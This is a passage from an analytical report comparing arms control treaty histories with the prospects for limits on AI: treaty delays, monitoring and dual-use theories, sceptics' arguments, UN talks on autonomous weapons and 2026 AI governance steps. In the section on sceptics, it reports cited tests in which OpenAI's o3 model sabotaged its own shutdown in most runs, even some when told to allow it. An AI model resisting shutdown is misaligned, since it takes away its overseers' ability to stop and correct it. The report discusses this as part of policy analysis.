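Some negotiations never begin. In late 1993 the UN General Assembly asked for two treaties, a ban on all nuclear tests and a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. The Conference on Disarmament, which acts only by consensus, was the expected forum for both. Talks on the test ban began in January 1994 and finished in under three years, but talks on fissile material still have not begun after 33 years. Pakistan has blocked them for much of that time, objecting that a ban on new production would leave India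 with the larger stock. Because these talks never began, a dataset of negotiations leaves out this treaty and its still-growing delay. Talks on autonomous weapons have begun, but they also depend on consensus.

### From signature to force

The limited test ban entered into force faster than any other of Bennett's ten treaties. The three powers signed it on 5 August 1963, and it took effect 66 days later, on 10 October. Only those three had to ratify it, and all of them wanted it.

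The Chemical Weapons Convention took four years and three months to enter into force, from its opening for signature in January 1993 to April 1997. It needed 65 ratifications, and governments had to prepare for inspections of their chemical industries before they joined.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and has still not taken effect. It cannot do so until 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors or research programmes when it was drafted, have ratified it. By September 2026, 179 of the 188 signatories had ratified, according to the Russian foreign ministry. The holdouts include three nuclear powers, the United States, Russia and China (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. States are still joining, including Tonga (CTBTO,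 *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*), but Tonga is not one of the 44, so its ratification brings the treaty no closer to taking effect.

Part of this delay results from how the talks ended. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), published by an international federation of doctors against nuclear war, recounts that the Geneva conference ended in August 1996 without consensus because India refused to accept the text. Supporters took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. This shortened N by avoiding a veto in Geneva, but it lengthened R because India was one of the 44 and could still keep the treaty from entering into force.

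These three treaties show the range, but the typical delay is modest. For Bennett's ten treaties, the median time from signature to entry into force is about 1.6 years, counting the comprehensive test ban as still waiting. Treaties on other subjects have similar delays. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, by the American intellectual property group KEI, lists 21 agreements that are not mainly about intellectual property. Their median delay is 1.9 years and their mean is 3.4.

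R may also matter less than its length suggests, because states often begin to comply before they have to. IPPNW considers all signatories of the comprehensive test ban compliant. The only countries known to have tested since it opened for signature are India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed. But that restraint is easier to abandon than a treaty in force. Lederer reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that Donald Trump accused Russia and China of already doing so, which both deny.

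### Most of the lag comes before the talks

For nine treaties from the case histories, the table below separates the wait before negotiations from the negotiations themselves. Each negotiation begins with the formal talks that led to the treaty, so any earlier attempts count as part of the wait. For mines and for chemical and biological weapons, the lag runs to the ban on possession.

| Treaty | Wait before talks, in years | Talks, in years | Talks as share of lag | Signature to force |
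|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban, 1963 | 13 | 5 | 28% | 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 20 | 3 | 13% | 1 year 8 months |
| SALT I missile freeze, 1972 | 10 | 3 | 23% | 4 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 54 | 3 | 5% | 2 years 11 months |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | About 25 | 6 | About 20% | 6 months |
| START, 1991 (multiple warheads) | 12 | 9 | 43% | 3 years 4 months |
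| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 70 | 9 | 11% | 4 years 3 months |
| Mine ban, 1997 | 134 | 1 | 1% | 1 year 3 months |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | 67 | 1 | 1% | 1 year 8 months |

Governments waited a median of 25 years before negotiating, and the talks lasted a median of three years. The talks took up a median of 13 percent of the lag, or 23 percent for the five nuclear and missile treaties alone. START had the largest share, but even there the wait was longer than the talks.

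A broader definition of negotiation would raise some of these shares. Counting the chemical weapons talks from the 1968 draft would raise their share from 11 to 32 percent. Bennett's interviewees also recalled that government scientists had worked for decades on ways to verify the chemical weapons and comprehensive test bans before formal talks began. Without that work, the talks would probably have taken longer.

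Preventive agreements are made before a weapon spreads, so they have no lag, but talks on them can also be slow to start. The talks that produced the Outer Space Treaty began in 1965, eight years after the first American proposal.

Three to five years is therefore a reasonable guess at the average length of successful talks once governments are negotiating seriously. That average is almost no help in predicting when talks will start. Governments would have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty 18 months earlier if the talks had taken half as long, but could have signed it seven years earlier if the talks had opened in 1958, when Ireland first proposed such a treaty at the United Nations.

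## Explanations of why agreements come late or not at all

Arms control talks usually take only a few years, so the main questions are why governments wait so long to open them and why some talks had little chance from the start. Scholars have proposed explanations based on how safely a rival can inspect a weapon, how closely the weapon resembles civilian goods, and how useful or shocking it is. Which past weapons AI resembles depends on the explanation.

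### The monitoring trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the obstacle to agreements is that inspectors see more than they came to check. A team that searches a base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a government can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

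The model is a game of many rounds between two states. One state could build a new weapon, and its rival wants to prevent that. In each round the rival either offers a settlement or takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt costs money and may fail. Inspectors make it easier for the rival to detect an attempt, but what they learn also improves the rival's chances in a war.

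Without a deal, the first state keeps inspectors out and tries to arm. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the state keeps them out even when everyone knows it is arming, because letting them in would only weaken it in a conflict.

A deal without inspectors works if cheating does not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has failed so far. S is what the two sides together save from a deal, G is the cheater's gain from getting the weapon, k is the cost of an attempt, and δ, a number just below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

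In a made-up example, S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If λ, the chance of quick success, is 0.1, the expected gain from cheating is 3, and the rival must detect at least 22 percent of failed attempts for the treaty to hold. If λ doubles to 0.2, the gain rises to 7 and the required detection rate nearly triples, to 63 percent.

If spies and satellites can detect enough to deter cheating, a treaty needs no inspectors. If they can't, the treaty needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather use what it learns to attack or outbuild the other side. Suppose that anything above 50 percent detection would tempt the rival to do so. A treaty that needs 63 percent detection to deter cheating is then impossible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

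In the model, a deal is also always possible if inspection reveals nothing else of military value. However strong the temptation to cheat, and even if neither side trusts the other, the two sides can add inspectors until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that guarded him and had hidden the weapons. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

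Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or air forces. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so a limit on air forces would have required inspections. Such inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have discovered how low its military stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if France learned of it, France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

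The third test is the Cold War, where the INF talks come closest to an experiment. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, the United States asked for access to a single missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that would show only whether a departing missile was a banned type. The Soviet leadership, meanwhile, had decided that its generals' objections to inspection had more to do with hiding waste than with protecting military power.

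These three arms races account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases were important, but that does not mean the trade-off explains 40 percent of arming. The evidence also comes largely from what officials said about inspection, and a government that does not want a treaty can cite inspection as its reason for refusing one.

The theory predicts that agreements follow improvements in monitoring, or new ways of inspecting safely, regardless of the weapon's age. The missile freeze fits this prediction, since the superpowers failed to agree on one in 1964 and succeeded in 1972, after reconnaissance satellites had improved. Multiple warheads fit it badly. In 1970 foreign radars could have detected violations of a ban on flight tests without inspectors, but the superpowers did not agree on a ban. Coe and Vaynman could reply that the temptation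 to cheat was too high, but nobody has measured that temptation separately from whether the states reached an agreement.

### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Vaynman, writing later with Volpe, attributed the 1972 freeze to a change in the rockets rather than in the satellites. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites, so a freeze on missiles would have meant inspecting both. By 1971 the military missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, so analysts could easily tell them apart.

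Both changes happened in the same years, so the dates do not show which one led to agreement. If the satellites did, better monitoring technology might make an AI treaty possible. If the rockets did, governments may have to wait until military and civilian AI systems look different, which may never happen.

Vaynman and Volpe build a general theory on two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses by looking at the technology's physical form, how it is produced and deployed, and how quickly it can be converted. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. A treaty needs more inspection when distinguishability is low, and inspection is more dangerous when integration is high, because inspectors will come across many unrelated military and commercial secrets.

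Their 24 technologies make 29 cases because some changed category as they developed.

| | Few uses | Used throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | 2 cases: space technology to 1970, long-range rockets after 1970. Agreements with various kinds of monitoring | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. Many agreements, with no inspection or restricted inspection |
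| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | 6 cases. Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles | 5 cases: cyberweapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970. One agreement, without verification |

The paper calls the bottom right cell the "dead zone". Nuclear technology, in the cell beside it, shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed intrusive inspection. But inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West Germany even saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union verify that it was not building a bomb.

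This theory predicts timing more clearly than the monitoring trade-off does. The chance of agreement should fall as a hard-to-identify technology spreads through the economy. Space technology fits this prediction well. States signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, when satellites had few uses and analysts could identify them. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first round Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Worse relations between the superpowers might also explain the failures, but the first round stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, around the time the same governments signed SALT II.

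The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not fit Vaynman and Volpe's theory. Biotechnology had by then been in the "dead zone", where the theory holds that agreements are unlikely, for almost twenty years, yet states banned possession of biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe count the case in their favour because the treaty had no working verification, and the Soviet breach supports them. But on that reading, only a well-verified treaty could count against the theory. The theory may be better at explaining whether an agreement can be verified than whether governments will sign one.

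Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The military purpose of an AI system may be visible only in its code, and states will not show rivals code that also runs their other weapons and their industries. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use AI instead of which systems they possess, because other governments can observe the effects of its use. But those governments can respond only after the damage is done.

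Governments could also limit civilian and military versions of a technology together, so that inspectors need not tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention this option for the years between the world wars, when the great powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles. The economic cost would have been absurd. A cap on every very large AI training run, whatever its purpose, would follow the same logic. Whether governments would accept it depends on how much civilian value they think they would lose.

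### Military value, horror and the criteria for a ban

The trade-off and the dual-use theory both concern whether states can check compliance with a limit, and assume that they want one. Scharre and Lamberth start with whether states want a limit, which they say depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its horror, meaning the suffering, civilian deaths or instability it causes. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them have kept them because no other weapon does what they do. Gas has some military value too, if only because it forces an enemy to fight in masks, but most states have concluded that this is not worth the suffering and the reprisals.

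A limit that states want may still be unworkable. Scharre and Lamberth list four conditions for a workable limit: a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, the practical ability to stay within it, a way to check whether others comply, and a small number of states whose consent is essential. Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. The superpower missile treaties had very complicated rules, but only two parties had to follow them, and in peacetime.

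Two legal scholars have compiled longer lists. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, uses six criteria: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. As Scharre and Lamberth summarise them, weapons are harder to regulate if they are effective, if armies have deployed them widely, or if field hospitals can treat the wounds they cause. Public disgust makes regulation easier. Novelty can make it easier or harder. Powerful states often try to restrain weapons that upset the existing order, but rarely succeed.

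According to Scharre and Lamberth, Rebecca Crootof considers only outright bans and names eight factors that affect whether they succeed. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or cannot be used in a way that spares civilians, if the text is narrow and clear, and if it builds on an earlier rule. It is less likely to succeed if the weapon has proved useful or is the only means of doing something. Public campaigns help a little. The last factor is how many states join, and which ones.

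These authors all treat military usefulness as the most important consideration, so bans should come soonest for the weapons that armies value least. Germ weapons fit this pattern, since states banned them within three years of the American decision that they had little tactical use. The INF Treaty of 1987 is an exception, because both sides considered the missiles modern and effective. Scharre and Lamberth could correctly reply that only two states had to agree. However, a weakness of lists like theirs is that they include so many factors, without weighting them, that one will fit almost any outcome.

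Watts's deployment criterion is easier to test because it is definite. It fits landmines, since nearly every army had them by the time of the first limit and the largest military powers have never accepted the later ban. It does not fit gas, because states banned its use in 1925, when almost every major army had it. Crootof's factors explain the gas ban better, since an earlier rule covered gas and its reputation was terrible.

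In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his criteria to weapons that choose their own targets. He judged a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the near future, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. More experience will reduce that uncertainty, but if the weapons prove effective, a treaty becomes less likely by the same criteria.

General-purpose AI does worse on most of these lists. It causes no particular kind of wound, its value seems very high, and even its definition is disputed. Scharre and Lamberth compare a rule of "no AI" to a nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industrial technology. States could never have kept such a pledge, but they did restrict a few products of industry, such as exploding bullets. By analogy, the AI limits most likely to succeed would cover particular uses that armies can do without.

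### The dilemma of acting early

Before a weapon spreads, few states have to agree, no army depends on it, and no officers have built careers on it. But governments do not know what they would be giving up, or how bad the weapon will be. Once it has been used in war they know both, but by then armies may rely on it. Scharre and Lamberth already see this problem with AI. Many governments expect AI to transform warfare and are reluctant to rule anything out. Even if those expectations prove exaggerated, armies may have built AI systems into their forces before anyone finds out.

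The two theories of monitoring make waiting look worse. If AI becomes harder to inspect safely as more of the economy and the armed forces use it, a later treaty would be harder to monitor as well as needing more signatures. But negotiators who act early have to guess how the technology will develop, and in 1899 they guessed wrong about both gas and aircraft.

Scharre and Lamberth advise basing early rules on a weapon's intended effect, as the ban on blinding lasers does, and leaving out technical details that will change. This advice is sensible but not enough. The 1899 gas declaration also referred to a weapon's purpose, and its words "sole object" still left a loophole. An early rule probably also needs a procedure for amending it as the technology changes.

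Early rules that fail may still help later negotiators. Scharre and Lamberth find that agreements tend to build on earlier ones, as the cluster munitions ban did on the mine ban. Governments never adopted the 1923 draft rules on air warfare, but the League of Nations invoked them when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court cited them in 1963 in judging the atomic bombings. Still, the drafts did not protect the cities bombed in the Second World War. If the greatest danger from AI is a single early disaster, a failed rule that helps negotiators write a better one later is worth much less.

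### The sceptics' case and the replies

Some critics think an AI treaty would do harm no matter when it was signed. Dodge and Hochberg make this case most fully in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

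Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States and China want different world orders, that AI gives power to whoever leads in it, and that neither government will accept a limit that reduces its power. They give two reasons why China nevertheless calls for international rules. The first is that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. The second is that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so a treaty that nominally slowed everyone down would help it catch up.

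They also argue that AI is unsuited to a treaty, in a section they say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote. Arms control works by counting and capping objects, but AI power comes from computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, none of which they think inspectors can usefully count. The same model can switch from drafting a legal brief to drafting a fraudulent email without any change an inspector could see. They warn that cooperation may even spread the danger, as when the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s trained people who later worked on nuclear weapons.

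They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and expertise, while developing its own AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these supplies will last five to ten years, and think good policy could keep it near ten.

In a study of a century of arms control, Dodge blames American failures on five mistaken beliefs: that trade makes rivals peaceful, that negotiating improves relations, that American restraint leads others to hold back, that rivals reason as Americans do, and that they will keep their word. Leaders of democracies who have promoted a treaty are also slow to admit that the other side is breaking it. Dodge thinks the United States would be safer with no treaties unless it changes how it handles them. She wants every American negotiating team to have a "red team" that looks for these mistakes, and wants Congress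 to demand a list of likely violations and planned responses.

Part of this case is hard to dispute, because there has been serious cheating, above all the Soviet biological weapons programme, and many treaties that lasted required little of their signers. Dodge quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who held that the hostility that makes arms control desirable also makes it fail.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a treaty works between enemies with opposed aims as long as each can detect cheating and respond to it. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies in 1972 when they froze their numbers of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. Unequal honesty is a reason to monitor the less open state more strictly, as the United States usually sought to do with the Soviet Union.

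But the model assumes that detection leads to punishment, and Dodge's strongest historical evidence is against this assumption. The Allies knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did very little about it. Satellites and inspectors cannot make governments willing to act. Dodge wants Congress to demand a list of planned responses from the administration. This might help, but, as she acknowledges, the list could not bind later administrations or Congresses.

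Her evidence on the Cold War is less convincing. She presents the growth in Soviet warheads after the 1972 agreements as proof that American restraint invites a build-up. But the freeze in those agreements did not limit warheads, and the United States had begun putting several on a single missile in 1970. Both sides expanded where the agreements allowed it, which supports wider limits as much as it supports having no limits.

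Dodge and Hochberg's point about counting also applies to the export controls they favour, which work only if governments can find out where the chips are and who is using them. To show that this is difficult, Dodge and Hochberg cite alleged smuggling through Singapore and attempts by Chinese organisations to access restricted chips through cloud services. If such evasion makes a treaty unenforceable, it also weakens export controls. If China agreed, a treaty would at least let inspectors enter its data centres, which export controls cannot do.

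Scharre and Lamberth had already considered several ways to verify AI limits. Besides controlling chips, states could restrict features that outsiders can see, for example by banning all small armed drones, whatever software they run. They could also set rules for visible behaviour, such as how an unmanned ship acts near other vessels. Inspecting the software itself is the weakest option, as the sceptics and their critics largely agree, because a state could install a banned version as soon as the inspectors left.

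Dodge and Hochberg also describe a danger that their policy does not address. A better model may be a good defence against a rival's model, but it does not protect developers from losing control of their own. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow it. They conclude that controlling the spread of advanced AI is very important, but still recommend going as fast as possible.

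As long as a few Western and allied companies control the supply of advanced chips, only a few governments would have to agree on a limit, and the United States has something valuable to offer China in return. Scharre and Lamberth warn that export controls could shorten this period by pushing the excluded country to build its own industry faster. If the advantage lasts five to ten years, the United States will probably have the most to bargain with during the years when Dodge and Hochberg advise it not to bargain.

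## How far AI has spread and what states have agreed

There is no single year in which AI was first fielded. Counting from the research programs of the 1950s would give a lag of about 70 years, which is as uninformative as a lag for Vaynman and Volpe's broad category of "firearms". Three narrower capabilities can be coded much as the weapons were: lethal autonomous weapons, frontier models, and AI that can do AI research. They appeared decades apart and have spread to different numbers of states.

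### Autonomous weapons

The starting year depends on what counts as selecting a target. The US Navy's Phalanx gun entered service in 1980 and can shoot down incoming missiles without an order for each shot. Israel's Harpy, a drone from about 1990, circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives on it. No person approves the specific radar it attacks, so it fits the definition well.

Diplomats usually mean a newer kind of machine that hunts people or vehicles. The best-known early candidate is the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that it had been used in Libya in 2020 and described it as able to attack without a link to its operator. The panel did not show that the drone had chosen a target by itself. Depending on the starting point, the time elapsed by 2026 is 46, 36 or 6 years.

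The number of states that have these weapons varies just as much. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre counted at least 30 states with defensive systems like the Phalanx. There is no reliable count of states with weapons that hunt people. Human Rights Watch (2026) refers to growing reports that armies are already using autonomous weapons in battle, and Faisal (2026), in *UN Talks on AI Killer Robots End With No Binding Rules*, names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But Faisal describes "AI-assisted" weapons, and a person still chooses the target for many of these.

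Other states can probably catch up quickly, because much of the autonomy is software that an army can add to drones it already owns. By March 2025, 48 states had large armed drones. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, told a New York meeting in September that the technology was becoming more accessible and would not stay with a few advanced states, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). A software update does not change how a drone looks, so outsiders may not learn when a state has made its drones autonomous.

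### Frontier models

OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. The later date is the better starting point for measuring the lag in agreements because ordinary people and governments then began to use such models in large numbers. The lag could also be measured separately for each new generation of models, just as it was measured for the missile and the multiple warhead separately from the bomb.

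At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies are some months behind, but they publish the weights of many of their models, meaning the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. The leading developers are all in the United States and China, but most of the world can use their models.

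Hariri and Wingender found that even the leading states took five to ten years on average to adopt a new weapon, so a gap of months is very short by comparison. If rivals trail the leader by eight months and treaty talks take four years, states will sign 40 months after rivals match the model that prompted the talks.

Open weights also rule out the usual remedy for a weapon that has already spread, which is for each side to destroy its stock and let the other check, as the INF Treaty required for missiles. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a smaller version of this problem. The Republican chairs of two congressional committees found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt,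 and warned that removing them later would take years. A treaty could still cover models that nobody has released, or the chips needed to run models on a large scale.

The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Rival governments may therefore learn of a new capability some time after it is developed, as they did with secret biological weapons programmes.

### AI that does AI research

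This row dates the capability to 2026, based on when AI models took the lead in research. Helping with research would be too low a bar, because models have helped to write code for years. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by the company's own models.

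Outside a company's own projects, the evidence comes from tests. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended research tasks to 24 human experts and to Claude Opus 5.5. The model chose experiments for a separate coding agent to run, then drew conclusions from the results. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

The United States certainly has this capability. China's position is less clear, but if its models stay only months behind, they should soon be able to do similar work. Research also requires large numbers of chips for experiments, so a state that has downloaded a model may still be unable to do much with it. For this row, it would be better to count the states that have both the model and enough chips than all the states that have the model.

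| Capability | First fielding | Who has it at the end of 2026 | How fast others catch up | Time without a binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | About 1990 (1980, 2020) | At least 30 states with defensive systems; unknown for weapons that hunt people | Probably fast for states with drones | At least 36 years (46, 6) |
| Frontier models | 2022 (2020) | Leading developers in the United States, with China close behind; users almost everywhere | Some months | At least 4 years (6) |
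| AI that leads AI research | 2026, under supervision | The United States; China unclear | Unknown; probably limited by chips | Less than a year |

All three rows are censored, because no binding agreement limits any of these capabilities. A limit signed now on AI that does research without human supervision would still be preventive.

### Thirteen years of mandates

The longest-running talks on any of the three take place in Geneva under the 1980 convention on especially injurious conventional weapons, to which states later added the ban on blinding lasers. The convention's members decide by consensus. Every few years they have given their experts a new mandate on autonomous weapons, and each mandate has come a little closer to a treaty.

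In 2013, states agreed only to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A review conference at the end of 2016 set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In December 2021, the next review conference told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Many states had wanted a ban, but opponents of any legally binding restriction included the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel (Fortune, 2021).

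The 2023 mandate went further, tasking the group with formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus (United Nations, 2025). That same year, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Delegates repeated the call at a later meeting, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

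Support grew as the deadline approached. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. By August 2026, more than 70 had said so, including 66 members of the convention (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). In the UN General Assembly, 156 states voted for a resolution on the subject in 2025, and 163 did on 29 October 2026. Such votes are a poor guide to a treaty's chances, because they aren't binding and no state can veto them.

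The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that all 128 members had accepted a text defining the weapons. Human Rights Watch thought the report was much weaker than earlier drafts, though it still left room for negotiations.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two timetables proposed for those negotiations before the November conference. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with the draft due in 2028.

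The conference accepted neither plan in full and ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the draft final document gives the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an international instrument. States will not decide whether the instrument should be binding until the group has written it.

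News reports differ on who was responsible for the weak result of the UN talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The Singapore broadcaster CNA, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), attributes the result to the United States and Russia, and Faisal adds Israel. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Under the consensus rule, any of them could have blocked a mandate alone.

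The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the new mandate is the first for an instrument rather than only parts of one, but it leaves open the question that has divided states since at least 2021.

These years are best counted as part of the wait (W), because states have never authorised negotiations on a treaty. A less strict coder could date the start of negotiations to the expert group's creation in 2016, in which case they have already lasted ten years, more than three times the median for the nine treaties examined earlier.

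States can reach agreement by consensus, as they did in the same forum when they banned blinding lasers once the Pentagon dropped its opposition. There has been no similar change of position on autonomous weapons.

Faisal reports that some participants now want to leave the forum, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1996. They would start with much broader support. At the 1995 review conference, 14 states favoured a mine ban, while in November 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one. A treaty made outside the forum could end the row's censoring under its formal definition, but it would not restrict the weapons of the United States, Russia and Israel if they stayed out.

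### Other agreements and proposals

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It was the first binding international treaty on AI, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the first day. Each party must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each must also consider whether to ban some uses, but the convention itself bans none, and it does not cover national defence. It also does not restrict how capable a model may be or who may have one, so it does not count as the first limit on frontier models. If it did, the lag would be only two years.

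The United Nations has mostly produced advice and meetings on AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces this work from a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A new scientific panel presented a preliminary report there on AI's risks and opportunities. None of this is binding, but a shared account of the risks could help later negotiators.

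Ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create an intergovernmental body called the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China proposed the organisation and will host its headquarters. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that it aims to promote cooperation and guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". Its reported aims include no limit on any AI system, but it could still matter later, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did. That agency began work in 1957, 11 years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relies on its inspectors.

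At the General Assembly in September, Finland and Norway led a declaration that asked for binding government oversight of frontier models in place of self-regulation by companies. The European Union and more than 20 states joined the declaration, which is not itself binding. On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked states to "explore all options", including "the idea of" a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) presents this as a proposal, but his wording was more cautious. He also said it was too late to call for a halt.

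A framework convention sets principles and creates institutions, but leaves detailed limits to later agreements. States signed the climate change convention in 1992 but did not agree on binding emissions caps for richer countries until 1997. States might therefore sign an AI convention of this kind fairly soon, yet all three rows could stay censored for years.

Three days after Balakrishnan's speech, President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Outside auditors could provide some of the inspection a treaty would need. But the accord is between one government and companies, so it is not a restraint agreement.

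The newest proposal came from Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, who on 30 November called on states to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 includes the governments whose consent matters most, those of the United States, China and Russia, but its declarations do not normally bind its members in law.

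| Date | Step | Participants | Binding | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2026 | Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | 128 states by 2026 | No | Nothing yet; work continues to 2028 |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Open to states worldwide | Yes, on parties once in force | Some effects of AI on rights; not defence |
| July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue | Governments and others | No | Nothing |
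| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Founding agreement between states | Nothing reported |
| September 2026 | Finland–Norway declaration | Over 20 states and the EU | No | Nothing; calls for binding oversight |
| September 2026 | Framework convention idea | Singapore | No | Nothing yet |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | US government and companies | No | Company conduct, voluntarily |
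| November 2026 | Trump–Xi understanding | United States and China | No known legal duty | Military decisions without humans, in principle |
| November 2026 | Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | No | Nothing yet |

### Washington and Beijing

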